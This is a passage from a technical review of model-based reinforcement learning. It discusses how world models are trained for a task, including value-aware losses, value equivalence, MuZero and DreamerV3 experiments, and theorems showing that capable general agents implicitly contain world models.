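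The last term is a constant. The ratio lowers the reward for transitions that are more common in the model than in reality, so the policy gains nothing from reaching outcomes that occur only in the model.

The model that maximises this bound predicts the wrong probabilities when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we add 11 to every reward in the bridge example to make them all positive. A successful crossing then earns 21, a collapse earns 1 and the road earns 16, so the bridge earns 15 on average. With an accurate model, the bound guarantees only 8.4 for the bridge. The best model for the bound multiplies each outcome's real probability by its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. This reduces the probability of collapse from 30% to 2% and raises the guarantee to exactly 15.

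An agent using this optimistic model with the ordinary rewards would expect 20.6 from the bridge and choose it. With the altered reward, both outcomes of crossing the bridge score $\log 15$ and the road scores $\log 16$, so the agent correctly takes the road.

Computing the altered reward requires the real probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. A classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from the model's. If it is as accurate as possible, the odds it gives that a transition is real equal $p/\hat p$. A collapse, with a probability of 0.3 in reality and 0.02 in the model, gets odds of 15 to 1. Training repeats these steps:

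1. Run the policy in the model, compute the altered rewards with the classifier, and improve the policy and the value function.
2. Train the classifier on pairs of real and predicted outcomes that share a starting state and action.
3. Adjust the model so that its predictions have high value and the classifier mistakes them for real ones.
4. From time to time, collect new data in the real environment.

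On a small grid where random noise pushed the agent around, this method learned faster than a standard model-free algorithm applied to the true dynamics. In the learned model, the noise tended to push the agent towards the goal, which probably made it easier to find. On another grid, the researchers forced the model to treat each block of nine squares alike, so it could not represent obstacles precisely. The agent still reached its goal because the altered reward steered it away from the places where the model was wrong. Without the classifier's term in the reward, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

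The full method worked less well on simulated robots because the classifier's term discouraged the policy from exploring states where the model was inaccurate. The researchers therefore kept the new training objective for the model but went back to ordinary rewards for the policy. This version lacks the guarantee, and the model and policy again have different objectives.

On three standard locomotion tasks, the simplified version performed about as well as MBPO, whose model trains by maximum likelihood. On four tasks with a robotic hand, where contact makes the dynamics hard to predict, it beat MBPO on all four and the model-free SAC on two. On one of these hand tasks, both the 2017 value-aware loss and a weighted likelihood like the one Lambert and colleagues proposed did poorly. Wei and colleagues describe the method in their survey as often winning by a large margin, but it didn't do so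 on the locomotion tasks. The robotic-hand results show that the new way of training a model can help, but they don't test the shared objective.

### Predicting a representation as well

Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) argued in *λ-models* that earlier failures of value-aware losses came from the design of the models. Those models predicted the raw state, whereas MuZero's model is latent, meaning it predicts a learned representation. Voelcker and colleagues tested Farahmand's iterative loss and MuZero's loss with latent models, in each case adding a second loss that trains the model to predict the representation of the next real state.

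Without the added prediction loss, the iterative method diverged on the harder tasks. The latent design greatly improved the results, but it also helped a baseline trained without any value-aware loss. Value-aware training clearly beat this baseline on only one of three tasks, which was to make a simulated humanoid run. On the easier walker and four-legged robot tasks, the difference was small. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss gave a steady advantage on these two tasks, but no method did better than random on the humanoid. The researchers still recommend value-aware losses because they found no case in which these losses did harm.

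They also found a bias in MuZero's loss, which trains both the model and the value function by comparing the value of the predicted state with the real reward plus the discounted value of the real state that follows. Suppose a perfect model of the bridge draws one outcome at random, independently of the real one, so it may predict a successful crossing when the real bridge collapses. The value function then learns to give both the success state and the collapse state the average of all real outcomes, which is 4, although the two are worth 10 and −10.

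When random noise was added to the humanoid's actions, performance with MuZero's loss fell to the level of the baseline at the highest noise, while performance with the iterative loss held up better. The mathematical result explains this only if the model's predictions are random, because a model that always predicts the same next state from a given state and action can avoid the bias by predicting a made-up state with a value of 4.

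Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, confirmed that the problem depends on randomness in the model, whether or not the environment is random. They also found that the iterative loss has a related fault when training estimates the model's average value from random samples. In the bridge example, if the model's collapse probability is $q$ and training draws one sample from the model, the expected loss is $120+160q$. This is lowest when $q$ is 0, so training would produce a model in which the bridge never collapses.

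The fault occurs because the sampled loss also penalises the spread of the model's predicted values. The researchers correct it by drawing several samples to estimate the spread, then subtracting that estimate from the loss. In the bridge example, the corrected loss is lowest at the true probability of 0.3. The researchers recommend using this loss only for the model and training the value function separately, because the correction cannot fully fix MuZero's combined updates.

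They first tested the correction on 1,000 small random problems with models too simple to represent the environment. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values of all the methods, including likelihood, except where the environment was almost deterministic. On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the results were mixed:

- The correction clearly improved MuZero's loss on the humanoid tasks, but made less difference on the dog tasks and with the iterative loss.
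- The iterative loss did at least as well as MuZero's, contrary to its earlier reputation.
- Models that predict a distribution did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid tasks, the best results came from models that predict a single state.
- The value-aware loss was stable without the added prediction loss, but achieved almost nothing on the humanoid tasks.

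### Balancing images and rewards

An agent that learns from camera images can also train its model to predict both images and rewards. DreamerV2, for example, adds the two losses together, but an image contains thousands of numbers and a reward is only one. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward loss on robot-arm tasks was about a hundredth the size of the image loss, so it had little influence on the model.

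Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster. On a task where the robot has to lift a lever, the original model had learned a false connection between the movements of the arm and the lever. It could predict that the lever would rise when the lever stayed in place, so it predicted the wrong rewards. Giving rewards more weight corrected this. But removing the image loss gave poor results that varied widely between runs.

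The best weights differ between tasks and change during training, so Ma and colleagues let the model learn them. The total loss is

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i}+\log(1+\sigma_i)$$

where $i$ stands for the image loss, the reward loss and the loss on predicting the next internal representation. A large $\sigma_i$ shrinks the corresponding loss but makes the logarithm larger. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the best values of $\sigma$ scale them to 0.99 and 0.62. Adding 1 inside the logarithm stops a very small loss from getting an enormous weight.

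This change raised success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on an object assembly task for which the original DreamerV2 never learned a useful policy. The change also improved DreamerV3. The gains were small on tasks with plain backgrounds and large, clear objects, where most of the image was already relevant. This fits the DreamerV3 test in which the agent depended mainly on image reconstruction. The model learns a great deal from images, but the image loss can give too little weight to a small detail that determines the reward.

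### What works best now?

A mixture of prediction and task signals is the best default for an agent that has one known task and limited data. TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own representation of the next state. According to Wei and colleagues, it substantially outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 continuous control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. RAMBO, which learns from fixed recordings, also mixes the two signals. It trains its model to assign high likelihood to the recorded data and to lower the value of the states the policy reaches in the model, which discourages the policy from exploiting the model's errors. RAMBO had the best overall results among the methods compared on four simulated-robot tasks.

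These comparisons don't isolate the effect of mixing the losses, because the agents also differ in other ways. The HarmonyDream and λ-model experiments are better evidence because they changed the losses and kept most of the agent the same. They suggest that prediction is nearly always useful on hard control tasks. They also suggest that the benefit of adding a task signal depends on how much of the environment the model can represent and how much of the environment is relevant to the task.

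MuZero is the main exception. Its model learned only from rewards, values and moves, yet it matched or beat earlier systems at Go, chess and shogi. In board games, a system can generate huge amounts of its own training data, so it depends less on the extra information in observations. A purely task-driven model is harder to learn with less experience. Ma and colleagues found that TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, learned slowly from images on three robot-arm tasks. They attribute this to the fact that it doesn't predict images.

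The two approaches can also overlap. Wei and colleagues describe a Control-As-Inference method, ALM, that starts from a shared objective for the model and the policy. The resulting loss trains the model to predict its own representation of the next observation, much like the added prediction loss in the λ-models. They conclude that a loss derived from the task need not bias the model towards high-value outcomes. ALM clearly outperformed SAC on five simulated-robot tasks after a fifth of the usual training.

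As of 2026, the problem remains open. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still lists objective mismatch among the main challenges and calls for losses that link model learning more closely to decisions. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) notes that research on task-driven training has not produced a common measure for comparing models trained in different ways.

Training for one task may also make a model less useful for others. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes one way to reduce this risk, which is to give the model the goal as an input so that it can focus on different details for different goals. Specialising may sometimes do little harm. When Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic grid model for new goals, it sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original and did not slow learning on dissimilar ones.

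## How much of the world must a model capture for one task, and for many?

A world model for one task can omit everything that doesn't affect the agent's estimates of value. Each new goal may depend on details that the model could previously omit, and a model that gives correct values for every possible goal must be exact. Mathematicians can state these limits precisely, but there are fewer tests on trained agents, and their results are harder to interpret.

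### How adding functions shrinks the set of adequate models

For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ of the state, the Bellman update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if both produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. The set $\mathcal{V}$ can include any function that gives each state a number, even an early and badly wrong estimate of value.

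In the example of the bridge with the flickering sign, the choice of functions determines how much the model must get right. A crossing has four possible outcomes, because the bridge holds or collapses and the sign is lit or unlit. The four probabilities sum to 1, so a model has three free numbers. Suppose the agent uses only one function, worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it collapses. The model must then put the probability of collapse at 0.3, but it can predict anything about the sign. If we add a function worth 1 when the sign is lit, the model must also get the probability of a lit sign right. A third function, worth 1 only when the bridge collapses while the sign is lit, fixes the last free number, so the model must match all four true probabilities.

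Adding policies or functions can never enlarge the set of value-equivalent models. If the policies cover every action in every state, and weighted sums of the functions can produce any function of the state, the set contains only the true model. For a known reward and a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Grimm and colleagues bound the number of dimensions in which an adequate model can still vary:

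$$\dim \le |S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of independent functions and $m$ is the number of independent policies. Functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The same holds for policies, except that the weights may differ from state to state, so $m$ cannot exceed the number of actions. With two actions, "always take the first" and "always take the second" are enough, because every other policy is a mixture of them.

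With 10 states and 2 actions, a model consists of 20 rows of 10 probabilities. Each row sums to 1, so an unrestricted model has 20 × 9 = 180 free dimensions. With $m = 2$, the bound for one function is also 180, as if the function had ruled nothing out. This happens because the formula ignores the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Including that rule removes another 20 dimensions, provided that no weighted sum of the functions is constant:

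| Independent functions ($k$) | Bound from the formula | Bound if each row must sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 160 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 |
| 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Goals can supply these functions. If the goal is to reach state 7 at the next step, the model must give the right probability of state 7 to value an action correctly. With ten such goals, one for each state, the model would have to get every transition probability right.

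A model has less to capture when the agent is limited. If an agent sorts the 10 states into three groups and gives every state in a group the same value, the model only has to predict the probability of moving to each group.

Value equivalence is also stricter than good planning requires. Model B gave the bridge the wrong value, but the agent still took the road.

### When maximum likelihood misses an adequate model

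A variation on an example from Grimm and colleagues shows how maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model that was available in its class. An agent earns 1 whenever it enters state 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and the model has to give states 1 and 3 equal probability as the next state:

| | Next is state 1 | Next is state 2 | Next is state 3 |
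|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$, reality | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Action $a$, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action $a$, value equivalent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action $b$, reality and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The maximum-likelihood model has the correct probability for state 2 but splits the rest evenly, so it understates the chance that action $a$ keeps the agent in state 1. The planner therefore picks $b$, which earns 0.625 per step in the long run, while $a$ earns 0.667. States 2 and 3 have the same value because both lead straight back to state 1, so only the probability of state 1 matters. The value-equivalent model has the correct probability of state 1 for both actions, although it wrongly gives zero probability to a move from state 1 to state 2 under action $a$.

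In the original example, action $a$ stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, which no model in the class can match. Training for value equivalence still produces a model in which $a$ is the better action, while maximum likelihood again produces one in which $b$ is better.

Tight limits on capacity hurt maximum likelihood most in the same paper's experiments, which used a 68-state grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling ball with a paddle, and the cart-pole. Each model learned from transitions collected by a random policy. The researchers limited the grid and ball-game models by forcing every prediction through a small number of intermediate categories, and limited the cart-pole networks similarly.

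Some of those comparisons gave value equivalence an advantage, because the researchers computed the exact values of random policies from the true dynamics and used them as training targets. A real agent would not have these values. Value-equivalent training still did better than maximum likelihood when the researchers used only functions that the agent could represent. For the cart-pole, these were five neural networks with random weights, redrawn at every update.

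### One reward and many policies

An agent with one task doesn't need correct updates for arbitrary functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in reality:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and every state } s$$

If a model gives the true value of every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in a given state, then an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in reality. The proof uses the fact that some deterministic policy is always optimal.

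A model can meet this condition and still be badly wrong about what happens next. Suppose an agent has no choices and alternates between states A and B, earning a reward of 1 each time it leaves A. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 5.26 and B is worth 4.74. A model in which the agent never moves, and earns 0.526 per step in A or 0.474 per step in B, gives exactly the same values.

The model fails when the goal changes. If leaving B now earns 1 and leaving A earns nothing, the true values are 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B. The old model gives 0 for A and 10 for B because it does not include the transition from A to B.

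Grimm and colleagues also trained models of the four-room grid to match the values of a set of policies. In one of these models, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. They prove that a model trained this way can ignore details, such as the background of an image, that don't affect the value of any policy in the set.

That condition is easy to break. Suppose the agent walks to the river before it can see the sign, then takes the bridge if the sign is lit and the road if it isn't. This policy is worth 4.5 on average, but a model that always predicts a lit sign gives it a value of 4. If the set contains this policy, the model has to predict the sign. Leaving the policy out does no harm here, because the model still ranks the road first.

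Requiring exact values for every policy can therefore leave the model very little freedom to differ from the environment. If we fix one action in one state and vary the policy everywhere else, each variation gives a new value function, and the model must predict the right value for that action under all of them. When the choice of action affects the return in every state, whatever the policy does elsewhere, these value functions are varied enough to determine all the transition probabilities. The diagonal moves probably remained in the trained model because it matched the values closely but not perfectly. With a single reward, most of the useful freedom comes from parts of the environment where choices don't matter and from leaving out policies that no sensible agent would follow.

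The theorems therefore make different demands on policies and goals:

| Result | Policies it needs | Functions or rewards it needs | Models that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to the true model | Enough to cover every action | Enough functions to build any function of the state | Only the true one |
| Optimal planning from correct values | All deterministic policies | One reward | Sometimes many, all of which give an optimal policy for that reward |

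### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero comes close to these ideas in practice. During training, its model rolls forward from a real position using the actions the agent took, and the loss compares its predictions with targets from real play and from MuZero's own search. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues showed that lowering a simplified version of this loss also lowers an upper bound on the model's value error for the policy that collected the data.

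This covers only one policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. The researchers stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values too, which led to a small but significant improvement on 57 Atari games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* measures how well MuZero's model evaluates different policies on cart-pole, a lunar-landing task and Breakout, using 20 to 30 trained agents for each. To isolate the model, the tests compare predicted and real rewards over a fixed number of steps. For the agent's own policy, the model was almost exact over short horizons, but its error grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to 10 steps, or five in Breakout, so it was not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

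The study also tested the model on every possible sequence of four actions, or eight on the cart-pole, and the error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Early models were also inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agent would learn later, at least on the cart-pole and the lunar lander. These errors limit how far planning can improve an agent, because a search won't find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

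The errors match what the theory predicts for a model trained on few policies, but they don't show that training on values caused them. A model trained to predict observations can also fail on actions that are rare in its data. The study suggests that such models might generalize better when data are scarce, but it did not test one.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examines the internal states of MuZero models for small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The states were more accurate in the board games than in the Atari games, and became less accurate in longer simulations. The researchers made the states readable by also training the models to reconstruct observations, so the results don't show how much a model learns from rewards, values and moves alone.

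### How many targets does a network need?

The dimension bound gives the number of functions that would determine a model exactly, but a network might learn more than its targets require, or less. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this with a small version of DreamerV3. Four slowly changing numbers determined part of each image, and a much more conspicuous distraction filled the rest. The network learned to reconstruct the images and to predict one or more values, each a weighted sum of the four numbers.

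With one value to predict, a linear readout of the network's internal state recovered only about 10% of the variation in the four numbers. Adding more independent values raised this share:

| Independent values to predict | Numbers the network learned | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 4 | 55% |

In a related test, giving a single target more weight did not make the network learn a second number. A network trained on a single reward can therefore fail to learn most of the relevant state, however heavily that reward is weighted. This one-for-one pattern is specific to weighted sums. Vakalis notes that a reward with a more complicated formula could depend on several parts of the state at once.

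Reconstructing images can make the extra targets unnecessary. In a control task where all four numbers were easy to read from each observation, the network learned all four from reconstruction alone. In every paired run, an agent trained with a single value earned at least 90% as much reward as one trained with the full set. Models that predict both images and rewards, as the Dreamer agents do, may therefore capture much more about the world than their reward requires, but only if the relevant details are prominent enough in the images to learn.

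### Can a model trained for one goal serve another?

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tested this by changing only the goal. They trained agents to reach the top-right room in four versions of a four-room environment, two seen from above and two in first-person 3D, and then moved the goal to the bottom-left room. In a fifth task, the puzzle Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and they moved the targets.

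DreamerV3 could not collect new data. The researchers relabelled its old recordings with the new rewards, then trained a new reward predictor on them and a new policy on trajectories simulated by the world model. When they froze the rest of the world model, the agent failed on all five new tasks. When they trained the whole world model, it succeeded only on the smallest grid.

Their alternative model also predicts images, but it has to compute rewards from a few named quantities, such as the agent's coordinates or the positions of the boxes, so changing the goal means replacing a formula. When the researchers gave the model the true coordinates during training, its agent learned all five new tasks almost immediately in imagination. Without further training, a planner using this model succeeded in 75.6% of test episodes, compared with 79.3% for the same planner with a perfect simulator. Most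 of the failures therefore came from the planner's limited search.

These results show that the usual way of reusing DreamerV3 can fail badly, but they are weak evidence that training the model on rewards is the cause. DreamerV3 never reliably learned the original task on the large grid or in Sokoban, so its failures there may have nothing to do with the change of goal. The successful models also received coordinates that DreamerV3 did not. A version without those coordinates still adapted to four of the five new tasks, though it also needed relabelled recordings. That version had learned from the original reward too, so training for one goal doesn't always prevent reuse. The researchers did not test a DreamerV3 model trained without rewards, which would have been the most direct comparison.

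Agents can also fail to adapt because of how they handle new data. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents performed almost optimally on a robot-arm task but could not adjust after one part of the environment changed. According to the paper, outdated data interferes with learning about the change, but an agent that discards it may forget what it had learned about the rest of the environment.

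An agent can prepare for unknown goals by using a pure world model. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes one that the agent later combines with a learned reward. An agent can also separate the part of a value that depends on the reward from the part that doesn't. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes VISR, a method that first learns features of the environment and a range of policies without any task reward. Given a task, the agent then needs only brief exposure to its rewards to estimate how much each feature contributes to the reward. Researchers have tested such methods mainly by adding a reward after a separate reward-free phase, with the dynamics held fixed, so it is unclear how well they work when goals and dynamics both keep changing.

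## Does a capable agent end up with a world model anyway?

A model that gives correct values for every goal must be exact, so an agent that succeeds at many goals might already have something close to an exact model, even if nobody trained one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. An observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, and the possible error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. The proof does not show that the agent stores these probabilities in a separate part of its network or uses them to plan.

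### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model of the system being controlled goes back at least to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In the paper's setting, the regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied.

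Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators, meaning those that make outcomes most predictable, always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome X and sometimes one that leads to outcome Y. It could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever is more common overall, so it is not one of the best. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler without changing the outcome.

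They call the resulting rule a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system, but this is a very weak sense of the word. If a gardener never waters an indoor plant, the plant dies whatever the weather. The outcome has zero entropy, so the gardener is a perfect regulator, and the "model" is a constant rule that ignores the weather. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem because it allows constant rules. Wentworth (2021) similarly objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator could copy the system's state to its output and still count as a model.

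In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a broader version that covers any agent that keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

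Wentworth also gives conditions under which an agent must store a model in a stronger sense. The agent receives information before it learns which decision it faces, so it has to keep whatever it might need. Suppose it hears reports about the bridge today and finds out tomorrow what the reward for taking the road is. If that reward is always 5, the agent only has to remember whether the probability of collapse is below 0.25. If the reward could be anything from −10 to 10, the agent has to remember the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities there is some reward at which the best choices differ. Wentworth's proof assumes that the agent decides optimally and stores as little as possible, which real agents rarely do.

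### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues need neither assumption. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out a series of repair steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

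A failure rate $\delta$ and a maximum goal depth $n$ describe how competent the agent is. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 48% of the time.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Goals with alternatives allow an observer to work out the probabilities. Suppose an agent has to cross the bridge 25 times, and someone rebuilds the bridge after each collapse. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

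- step left at the start, and then have at most $k$ collapses;
- step right at the start, and then have more than $k$ collapses.

The agent's first step shows which alternative it is aiming for. If the true probability of collapse is 0.3, the chance of at most 6 collapses is 34% and of at most 7 is 51%. An optimal agent therefore steps right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 on. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can estimate the probability of collapse as 7/25, or 0.28.

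An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has only slightly more freedom. It can step either way when $k$ is 7, because the two chances are 51% and 49%, but it still has to step right at 6 and left at 8. The estimate is then either 0.28 or 0.32.

The same method works for any transition. If its true probability is $P$ and the observer's estimate is $\hat P$, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

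The proof takes three steps. Let $N$ be the number of repetitions, and let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which the agent aims for "at most $k$":

1. The agent aims for "at most $k^*$" on this goal, and it aimed for "at least $k^*$" on the one before. Its failure rate is limited, so each of these must have a true chance of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. When $\delta$ is 0 this is one half, so $k^*$ is the median.
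2. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a result at least $t$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. So $k^*$ lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean, $NP$.
3. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. Each repetition takes two sub-goals and the opening step takes one, so $N = (n-1)/2$. Dividing by $N$ gives the bound.

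For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound gives these limits:

| Depth | Repetitions | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The last row shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals a good deal if it keeps that rate on very long goals.

This is a demanding condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose each action based only on the current state and goal. They proved that, for any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal unless it is optimal. However, the proof by Richens and colleagues only requires the agent to do well on the either-or goals, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the condition further by limiting the agent's average shortfall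 rather than its worst result on such goals.

Long goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can choose perfectly for every goal about the next step without revealing the size of any transition probability. It only has to pick the action most likely to reach the goal. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whether the outcome has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. In the earlier example, ten one-step goals determined the whole model because the model had to give each action its correct value, which is a stricter requirement than picking the best action.

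### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for agents with the least training and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 for agents with the most training and goals of depth 200 or more. Longer goals alone lowered the error of the least-trained agents only to 0.155.

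The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. But each agent had learned an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes extracting world models from model-free agents trained to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of four goals. Each model was extracted from the agent's Q-function, which estimates the return for every action. In theory, exact recovery in a continuous environment requires infinitely many goals, but four were enough to extract an accurate model. Agents with higher returns tended to have more accurate extracted models, and policies trained in those models tended to do better on new goals. However,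 the agents differed in network size, which could have affected all three measures independently. A Q-function also contains more information than a policy, because it gives a number for every action, not just the agent's choice.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

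If an agent flips a coin to decide its first step, it achieves the either-or goal half the time, whatever the probability of collapse. Even the best agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate is at most 0.5, but an observer can't learn anything about the probability of collapse from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The observer then looks for the point where the agent begins to favour stepping left. The guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error is 0.087 instead of 0.056.

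The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it covers even an agent that sees nothing. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it happens to cross the bridge. Only its first step matters, and to choose that correctly it must account for the probability of collapse. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

The goals in this proof refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. The result does not hold if goals refer only to what the agent observes and all states look the same. The best policy then does not depend on the dynamics, so nobody can recover them from the agent's behaviour. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover when the agent can tell some states apart but not others.

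Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 7 collapses in 25 crossings" covers more than 700,000 possible sequences of results, but a goal can offer a choice between only two. Suppose an optimal agent aims for three safe crossings in a row rather than a single collapse, but aims for a single collapse rather than four safe crossings in a row. If the probability of collapse is $p$, then $(1-p)^3 \ge p \ge (1-p)^4$, so $p$ lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

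### Recovering, storing and using a model

The statement that an agent "contains a world model" can mean three different things:

- An observer can work out the environment's dynamics from the agent's policy.
- The agent stores the dynamics in a distinct part of its network, separate from its rules for choosing actions.
- The agent plans with the dynamics, by predicting what possible actions would lead to and comparing the results.

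The theorem proves only that an observer can work out the dynamics. In principle, an agent could act from a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could find the switching points in the table and calculate all the transition probabilities from them, even though no entry is a probability and looking one up involves no planning. A real network is far too small to hold such a table, so learning the dynamics once and computing actions from them may be easier, but the theorem does not prove this.

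An agent can also have learned more than its choices show. If it has learned the dynamics but plans badly, it may fail at too many goals for an observer to recover those dynamics from its choices. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out what it stores and uses.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The agent has no explicit world model, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each move. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property from a network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given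 only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the agent's future route.

To test whether this information guided the agent, the researchers designed 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity by adding the patterns that the probes associated with the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar strength. A similar test with routes for boxes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

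This is good evidence that the agent plans, but weaker evidence that it stores a separate world model. The probes read out what the agent was going to do and which boxes it would move, but they did not show that the network could predict the result of every action in every position. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them, whether or not it has an explicit model. Their evidence for the evaluation step is mostly examples, such as a plan that begins with a blocked route and then changes to a longer one that works.

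The network's layout also matches the board square by square, which may make plans easier to form and to detect. The researchers found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

Many other interpretability studies look for a representation of the current state, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. Richens and colleagues distinguish this from a world model, because a network can represent where the pieces are without being able to predict what a move will do.

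### Why many goals require accuracy

The theorem is compatible with objective mismatch because a narrow task and a wide range of goals require different things of a model. The choice between the bridge and the road depends on a single threshold, so Model B's estimate of 0.5 led to the better choice even though Model A's estimate of 0.2 was more accurate.

The 25-crossing goals have many thresholds. An agent using Model A would step the wrong way when $k$ is 5 or 6. An agent using Model B would do so for every $k$ from 7 to 11, and some of these mistakes would greatly reduce its chance of success. When $k$ is 11, it would aim for more than 11 collapses, which has a 4% chance, when the alternative has a 96% chance. Across these goals, the more accurate model leads to fewer mistakes. With enough thresholds, any large error in the model causes a wrong choice at one or more of them.

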